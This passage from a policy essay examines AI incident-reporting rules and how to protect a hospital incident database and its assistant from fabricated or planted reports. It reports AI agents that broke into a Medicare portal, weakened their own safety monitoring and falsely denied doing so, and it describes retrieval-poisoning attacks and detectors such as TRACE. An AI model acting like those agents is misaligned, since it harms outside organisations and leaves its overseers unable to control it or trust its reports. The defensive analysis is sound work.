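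Starting with security incidents would also leave out safety incidents. Wei and Heim define security as protecting an AI system from outsiders and safety as protecting outsiders from the system. A programme limited to security would collect reports of stolen weights and manipulated prompts but miss a wrongful denial of benefits or a harmful conversation with a teenager. An AI system that used its records would learn about attacks on AI but little about harm from AI that worked as its developer intended. The invented SQLite flaws also show that long experience with security reports does not guarantee that anyone verifies them.

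McGregor's advice to companies is practical, but following it would leave little for others to learn from. An engineer can use a requirement such as "ask for confirmation before deleting files", but without information about the incident that led to it, nobody outside the company can tell how often the problem occurred or whether the requirement solved it.

### OpenAI's 2026 disclosures

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one incident in June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident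 "completely unacceptable".

At least two months passed between the breach and the notice, much longer than any deadline in the table. But the public facts do not suggest that those laws would have required a report:

- **California and New York:** There is no sign that anyone was hurt or that thieves took the model's weights. The fourth trigger would require the agent to have deceived OpenAI in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe.
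- **The EU:** Article 73 is not yet in effect, and it covers only high-risk systems on the EU market.
- **H.R. 9333:** OpenAI could have reported the underlying flaw but would not have had to.
- **H.R. 9477:** This bill lists attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, so it probably would have required a report within seven days if the Commerce Department had designated the model.

Even then, the report would have gone to Washington. None of these texts requires a developer to warn the foreign organisation whose system its agent broke into, although that organisation needs to know most urgently.

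The breach is also hard to classify under McGregor's proposal to start with security incidents. It was a security incident for the Australian portal but a safety incident for OpenAI, whose system harmed an outsider. A security-first programme would need to decide in advance which classification to use.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). These cases come close to the fourth trigger, and a developer could argue either way about whether they meet it. An agent that believes it has permission to weaken a monitor may not be deceiving anyone when it does so,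 but the false denial looks more like deception. OpenAI published the cases, so outsiders can judge for themselves.

Companies may disclose fewer incidents if doing so leads to stricter laws. In July, after a hack by an OpenAI model, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A competitor with similar incidents might decide it is safer not to disclose them.

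Investigators need more than the "short and plain statement" that the state laws require to work out why an agent did something. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the possible causes into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; the context, such as hidden instructions on a web page; and the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. They propose giving investigators access to the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used, so that they can tell these causes apart. In the monitoring cases, the logs might show whether the agent had misread its instructions or had looked for an excuse. But logs can contain private data and details that would help an attacker, so a full report would usually have to stay confidential.

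### What a model would learn from published incidents

Suppose a company has 200 agent incidents in a year. Its own monitoring catches 100 of them, and outsiders discover the other 100. The company publishes accurate reports on 30 of the incidents it caught, which make its safety team look competent, and on 3 of those that outsiders discovered. A model trained only on these 33 reports would learn that monitoring catches 91 per cent of incidents, when the real figure is 50 per cent. If another developer then asked this model how much human supervision an agent needs, its answer could be far too low.

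The model would also learn little about failures that the company never noticed, could not explain or settled out of court. Most of the incidents it learned from would have a known cause and a completed repair, so it might learn to predict both for every failure. OpenAI's admission that it could not explain the monitoring cases is valuable partly because companies have little reason to publish such statements.

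Comparisons between companies would be even worse. A model given 19 published cases from OpenAI and none from a competitor would probably rate OpenAI's agents as more dangerous, although the competitor may have had incidents it didn't publish. If customers or insurers relied on such ratings, they would penalise the company that disclosed more and give other companies another reason not to publish incidents.

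No experiment has trained a model on company disclosures and measured these errors, so they remain predictions. Officials could test them in part by comparing the confidential reports with what the same companies published. California and New York could include the results in their annual reports without naming anyone, such as the number of reviewed incidents that developers had already made public. The comparison would be limited because both states require reports of only a narrow set of incidents, and most of the 200 incidents in the example would never reach either office.

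## Protections from intake to correction

Reporting laws can bring in more reports, but whoever runs the database still has to check whether they are true. In the hypothetical infusion-pump database, a fabricated report can mislead a nurse only after someone accepts it and a search returns it, so the hospitals have several chances to stop it. If they fail, they need a way to find the report and withdraw it.

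### Checking reports at intake

Only staff at member hospitals can file reports in the pump database, so someone has to confirm where each filer works. If the database's operator does this, it will hold a list of who reported what, which a court or an angry manager might obtain. A trusted third party, such as a professional register of nurses, could check instead and tell the operator only that the filer qualifies.

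| Protection | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Outsiders, and one person posing as many | A dishonest employee | Running the register, and losing reporters who distrust it |
| Follow-up call | Vague reports and careless inventions | A confident liar, or an honest nurse with a wrong memory | 2,500 hours for 10,000 reports at 15 minutes each |
| Filing limit | A flood of reports from one person | A single false report, or several people acting together | Real reports from a nurse who sees many faults |

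None of these adds the reports that nobody filed, so they leave most reporting bias in place.

Follow-up calls also conflict with anonymity. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a system whose designers refused anonymous reports, partly because investigators would not know whom to ask for details. The designers also thought that merely offering anonymity might suggest that the hospital punishes people. A compromise is to give each report a random case number, which the filer can use to read investigators' questions and answer them without giving a name. Investigators would still get no answers from filers who never check back.

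The best follow-up can be done without the filer. Many infusion pumps record alarms and button presses, so a form that asks for the pump's serial number lets an engineer compare the report with the device's log. But ward staff may infer from the engineer's visit that somebody filed a report.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) addresses this problem by adding randomness to an auditor's choice of whom to audit, so an audit does not prove that anyone complained. The protection weakens in proportion to the number of reports a person files. If one report can change the probability of any visible outcome by at most 2 percentage points, five can change it by up to 10. A filing limit can therefore protect the filer as well as the database.

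### Anonymous credentials with a filing limit

An anonymous credential lets an operator enforce a filing limit without recording who has filed. It is a digital proof that someone belongs to an approved group, and it does not reveal which member they are. Meta's *Anonymous Credential Service* (2022) explains that if an operator dropped the identity check to protect privacy, anyone could inject false data.

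Suppose the hospitals allow each nurse five reports a year. With the simplest credentials, called blind signatures, filing works like this:

1. The nurse's phone picks a random serial number and disguises it with a secret factor, which is known as blinding.
2. The phone logs in to the register and sends the blinded number. The register checks that the nurse is on the staff list and has received fewer than five signatures this year, then signs the blinded number and returns it.
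3. The phone removes the secret factor. This leaves a valid signature on the original serial number, which the register never received.
4. Days or weeks later, the phone sends the report, the serial number and the signature to the database without logging in.
5. The database checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used that serial number before.

A toy example with the RSA signature method shows why removing the factor works. The register's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33. The phone picks serial number 5 and factor 2, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The register raises this number to the power of its private key and gets 28. The phone divides by 2, which gives the signature 14. Anyone can check it with the public key, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of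 5, the serial number. The register handled only 7 and 28, and another factor could have produced that 7 from almost any other serial number. Real keys have more than 600 digits.

The limit depends on the accuracy of the register's count. *Differential Trust* (2026) points out that credentials do not stop one person from posing as many unless something outside the system limits how many credentials each person gets. A corrupt administrator could also invent nurses. The hospitals could reduce this risk by splitting the signing key between them, so that, for example, any three of five must cooperate to issue a credential. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) calls this threshold issuance.

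Newer designs need only one credential for many reports. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, a draft internet standard, give each credential a secret number m. With every report, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and sends a tag:

tag = (m + i)⁻¹ T

Here T is a point on a mathematical curve, which the software derives from a public label such as "pump reports 2027", and i is a counter that starts at 0. The phone keeps i hidden but proves that it is below the limit. If the limit is five, i can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the nurse can produce only five different tags. A sixth report would have to reuse a tag, so the database would reject it. The next year's label gives a new T and five new tags.

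Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) reports that a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue one such credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of another type. The time saved hardly matters for five reports a year, and the credential has two drawbacks that matter more. The hospitals cannot revoke it, so a nurse caught inventing reports could keep filing up to the limit. The issuer and the database must also share the private key, which would let a dishonest operator create credentials for people who don't exist. Blind RSA signatures don't require a shared private key, so they may suit the pump database better.

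The largest real deployment collects app data, not safety reports. Meta (2021) completed a global roll-out on WhatsApp, where phones use anonymous tokens to send reports of crashes and undelivered messages. Each phone can get a limited number of tokens before the key changes, and can use each token up to 64 times a day. Reusing tokens saves work but lets the server link reports that share a token. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the company also uses anonymous credentials to admit requests to its AI features.

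A smaller pilot in Barcelona, a petition website, was closer to incident reporting because people used it to express opinions they might want to keep private. According to U4SSC's *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*, an outside issuer verified participants, and the website did not receive their identity data.

These systems can fail in ways a nurse would never notice. A malicious register could sign each person's tokens with a different key and use that key to recognise them later. Meta described this attack in 2022, along with a defence in which phones check every new key against a published one. Yet when the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the WhatsApp AI system in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the first of the 28 issues it listed was that changing the credential keys could reveal users' identities.

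The text of the report can also identify the nurse, for example if it includes the sentence "I was the only nurse on the ward that night". Meta removes internet addresses before the data reach its logging server, but no credential can hide identifying details in the text.

Some designers prefer to be able to identify people who file false reports. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (Yu, Jie and Li, 2025) proposes a whistleblowing system that hides the filer among a group but allows malicious reports to be traced. This would deter fabrication, but someone has to decide which reports are malicious, and a nurse who accuses a powerful surgeon may not trust that person.

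### Labels, signatures and original text

A report can pass every intake check and still be wrong. The database should therefore store how much support each report has, in a form that software can use:

| Label | What it requires | How the assistant could word it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | One person's account | "A nurse reported that..." |
| Corroborated account | Evidence that did not come from the filer, such as the pump's log | "A report, which the pump's log supports, describes..." |
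| Official finding | The conclusion of an investigation | "The hospital's investigation found..." |

Labelling each claim is better than labelling each report as a whole, because an investigation may have established that a pump stopped while the reason is still one nurse's guess. Labelling claims takes longer, and staff will label most of them "allegation" because nobody has time to investigate everything.

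Other provenance fields can record how the report arrived, who checked it, and whether anyone paid or helped the filer. Software often strips such fields when it turns records into plain text for a language model, so each retrieved passage needs to carry its label. A fabricated report could begin with the words "Official finding", so the assistant has to take labels only from fields that filers cannot edit and show the model clearly where the narrative starts.

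Signing each version of a report protects the stored text from unnoticed changes. Whenever staff save a report, software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. The software includes the previous version's fingerprint in the calculation and signs the result. If outside organisations keep copies of the fingerprints, even the operator cannot rewrite an old report unnoticed. This would partly answer the worry that officials with unrestricted access to VAERS might alter it. Staff can still delete a patient's name from the text and leave the old fingerprint in place. A signature shows only that a report has not changed since it was signed, so a false report can still have a valid signature.

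The AI Incident Database keeps source documents separate from its editors' summaries. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to treat adding a source as preserving evidence. Editors may remove advertisements and menus, but must not silently paraphrase, summarise or "improve" the text. If a conversion is unusually drastic, they should keep the original file so that someone else can check the conversion.

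The same rule suits AI summaries of pump reports. If a nurse writes "I think the alarm was false" and a model shortens this to "false alarm", the summary omits the nurse's doubt. The database can store the summary as a separate record, with the model's name and a link to the exact version it summarised. The assistant can search the summaries for speed, but should answer from the original. This uses some extra storage and makes prompts longer.

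### Counting independent sources

Suppose one nurse files three fabricated reports that a certain alarm is usually false, and the assistant retrieves them with two genuine reports that contradict them. A majority vote favors the fabricated claim three to two. If the software counts the nurse's three reports as one source, the genuine reports win two to one.

Grouping would also have prevented the earlier false alarm in signal detection, where three fabricated reports raised a product's proportional reporting ratio from 1 to 4. If the three had counted as one report, the ratio would have risen to just under 2, and the product would have had two reports of the event, one fewer than the rule requires.

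People who file separately are not always independent either. The law firm's two hundred clients are different people, but one firm selected them all. Statisticians handle this with an effective number of sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of reports and ρ measures how closely they depend on one another, from 0 for independent to 1 for copies. Three reports by one fabricator, with ρ = 1, count as 3 / 3 = 1. With ρ = 0.1, the two hundred clients count as about ten. The difficulty is choosing ρ, since nobody can measure it directly and the result depends heavily on it.

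Grouping can also hide real incidents. At some hospitals, one safety officer files every report on behalf of colleagues, so thirty incidents would be counted as one. The form should therefore ask separately who saw the event and who is filing. Wrong groups must also be easy to undo. The AI Incident Database's ordinary interface cannot reverse a merger, so Atherton and McGregor warn editors that similar names do not prove two entries are the same.

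#### Grouping before removing identity

De-identification can make it impossible to count separate reporters, as it does for NASA's aviation reports. If one nurse files three reports about the same alarm and staff then delete the names, wards and exact dates, the reports may look as if three nurses wrote them. Similar phrasing might suggest a single author, but a language model can easily reword each report.

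Anonymous credentials alone do not prevent one person's reports from being mistaken for several people's. Yun and colleagues designed their tags so that nobody can link two reports from the same person. The credential would limit Ana to five reports, but three of her reports would still look like they came from three people.

Software has to group Ana's three reports before it deletes her name, which it could do by giving them the same random group number. The number doesn't identify her on its own, but if the narrative in one report does, the number links her to the other two as well. As a compromise, WhatsApp uses a pseudonym that changes periodically, so that Meta can count how many people had a crash instead of how many crashes occurred. The pump database could use a different group number for each combination of person and pump model, and change it every year, but it would then miss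 a campaign that spreads across several models or years.

A small change to Yun and colleagues' method could group reports without ever revealing who filed them. The label would name one alarm on one pump model, and the limit would be one report. A second report from Ana about that alarm would produce the same tag as her first. Under the draft standard, servers must reject a repeated tag, but the database could instead accept the report and group it with the first. Ana's reports about other alarms would have different tags, so nobody could link them to these. She could still evade the grouping by filing under a neighbouring alarm code. The hospitals would also need modified filing software, because the standard version blocks reports over the limit. Nobody appears to have tried this for incident reports.

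### Planted test reports

Operators can test these protections by submitting fabricated reports of their own. Jim Laidler tested VAERS this way with his Incredible Hulk report, though without the agreement of the agencies that run it.

The hospitals can test the assistant by planting reports in a copy of the database and asking questions there, so that no nurse receives a false answer. The questions should cover whole topics, not just a few prepared wordings. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack studies covered attacks meant to have broad effects, such as on any future question about a topic, but only 2 of 56 defence studies addressed such attacks.

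Testing the intake staff is harder, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested. An unannounced test requires planting fake reports in the live system, which raises three ethical problems. A nurse might act on a fake report that slips through. Staff who investigate the fake report have less time for real dangers. And reporters may lose trust in an operator that fabricates reports.

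The hospitals could reduce these risks by telling staff that tests take place, but not when, and by never using the results to punish anyone. An independent person would keep a list of the test reports, and software would remove each one after the intake decision, before it reached the search index or the statistics. A test report could also describe a harmless alarm as serious, so that a nurse who believed it would check a pump unnecessarily rather than ignore a real warning.

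The results will be imprecise. If staff catch 15 of 20 test reports, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent. If they catch all 20, they may still miss up to 14 per cent of such reports. Planting hundreds would give a better estimate but take far more staff time. The tests also cover only the kinds of fabrication the testers thought of.

A test also needs genuine reports, because otherwise the staff or a filter could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The hospitals could disguise old reports that gave the first warning of a real fault, submit them again, and count how many are accepted.

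### Tracing a bad answer

The assistant might wrongly tell a nurse that an alarm is harmless. The simplest way to help trace such an error is to log every answer, along with the question and the exact version of each report the assistant retrieved. An engineer can then remove one report at a time and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the removed report may have caused the error. This method fails when two planted reports support the same answer, because either is enough on its own. With five reports, however, the engineer can test all 32 combinations. The log can also show which nurses received answers based on a report that later proved false. Because it records what each nurse asked, the log also needs protection.

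Researchers have also built tools that look for planted documents automatically. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present one called TRACE, which runs before the assistant answers. It measures how strongly each word in the retrieved documents affects the probability that the model will begin with "Yes, the answer is:". For a word with embedding xᵢ, the measure is

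influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

TRACE measures a word's influence by how fast the log of the target phrase's probability changes when the word's embedding changes slightly. It picks the most influential words in each document and keeps those that recur across several documents. It then repeats the measurement with each remaining phrase as the target, and raises an alert if the same influential words keep recurring.

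Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on general-knowledge questions. They planted five PoisonedRAG texts for each question, and the system retrieved five documents at a time. In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95 to 100 per cent of the attacks on three models. RAGForensics, an earlier tool that searches for the source after someone doubts an answer, detected 85 to 99 per cent and took longer. A more balanced setting of TRACE detected 88 per cent and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean questions. It also identified at least part of the attacker's intended answer about 81 per cent of the time, which an investigator could use as a search term.

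At those rates, if one question in a thousand retrieved planted reports, a hospital would get about 150 false alarms for every real detection. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen rather than an automatic block.

TRACE is also poorly suited to incident reports. It detects agreement between documents without checking whether what they agree on is true. On 17 sets of honest documents in which at least three supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39 per cent. Several nurses who independently describe the same fault could trigger an alert, while TRACE cannot reliably detect a single fabricated report. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models online do not usually provide.

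### Withdrawing a report everywhere

Deleting a report from the main database leaves it in every copy and in everything that people or software made from it. A complete withdrawal has several steps:

1. Staff mark the report as withdrawn, with the date and the reason, and keep the text where only investigators can read it.
2. Software removes the text and its embedding from the search index and clears any stored answers that used it.
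3. Staff follow the provenance links to summaries, training sets and "lessons learned" based on the report, and correct or recreate them. Someone also reruns the counts.
4. The operator publishes a signed list of withdrawn report numbers, which outside users can check before they use their copies.
5. The hospital contacts the nurses who received an answer based on the report.

Models that trained on the report need retraining, since unlearning methods are still unreliable.

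The AI Incident Database has some of these protections. When editors merge duplicate entries for a company or product, the retired number redirects to the surviving entry, so old links still work. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to use downloaded copies only to find possible problems, and to check the live site before changing anything. Neither measure corrects the copy held by a developer who downloaded the data a year ago and never looks at it again. The operator could require users to apply the withdrawal list before they get new data, but could not easily check that they comply.

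To check how well withdrawal works, the hospitals could add a test report to a copy of the whole system, let software summarise and count it, withdraw it, and then search for what remains of it.

A pump manufacturer might also misuse the withdrawal process by demanding the removal of true reports or flooding the operator with complaints about them. The operator should require evidence for removal requests, tell the person who filed the report where possible, and allow an appeal. Reviewing each report separately is slow, but rejecting a whole batch can remove true reports with the false ones. MITRE appeared to reject the whole batch of SQLite-related entries, which would have removed one real bug along with the 54 invented ones.

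### What these hurdles cost honest reporters

The main objection to these protections is that any hurdle to reporting also deters honest people, who far outnumber fabricators. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pump reports are fabricated, and a strict identity check would deter 90 per cent of fabricators and 20 per cent of honest staff. The hospitals would lose 1,998 genuine reports to stop 9 false ones. The loss would matter most for rare faults. If seven nurses would have reported a new fault without the check, and the algorithm is set cautiously to require seven reports before raising a signal, the chance that all seven still report it is only about one in five.

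The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the real one is uncertain, but surveys suggest that the effort of filing a report discourages staff from doing so. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77.4 per cent of staff had filed no incident report in the past year. Long, complex forms discouraged 30.3 per cent, and 31.3 per cent blamed the lack of feedback. In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, staff at three South African hospitals made similar complaints about a paper form, and one doctor said, "We don't have time for that."

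The evidence on identifying reporters is mixed. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 58.6 per cent of nurses said that anonymous or confidential reporting would help, and 48.7 per cent said that shorter forms would. The same study cites a hospital where reports rose by 33.6 per cent with a new electronic system that was anonymous and confidential. The figure does not show how much of the rise was due to anonymity, confidentiality or the convenience of the new system.

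*The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* reports contrary evidence from a survey of 1,002 trainee doctors about meetings where doctors discuss cases that went badly. Trainees whose programmes presented cases anonymously found the meetings less punitive, but were no more comfortable about submitting their own cases. These findings concern discussions among colleagues rather than a database, and how comfortable trainees felt about submitting cases rather than whether they did so.

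None of these studies tested anonymous credentials, so they do not show how many reports such credentials would deter. The safest design would require little of the nurse during filing. The hospital's software could obtain the year's credentials in the background, the form could ask for only a few facts, and staff could check the rest later. A nurse who could not use a credential could still file, and the database would label the report as unverified. The operator could then give unverified reports less weight in counts while keeping their content.

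A filter that learns from past reports may reject the first report of a new danger because it treats unfamiliar reports as suspicious. Suppose it rejects the 1 per cent of pump reports that least resemble the rest. These would probably include the first account of a new fault, since the nurse who wrote it had no earlier reports of that fault to copy. An attacker could still get a fabricated story about a common alarm through by copying the style of earlier reports.

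The hospitals can use such a filter to decide which reports people read first, instead of which to reject. At 20 minutes each, the 100 unusual reports would take about 33 hours to review. Reviewers can also dismiss a true report because they have never seen anything like it, so the database should keep the reports they doubt and compare each new report with them. If a second nurse describes the same strange fault, software can send both reports back for review. It would first have to check that different people filed them, because otherwise one person could confirm a report they made up.
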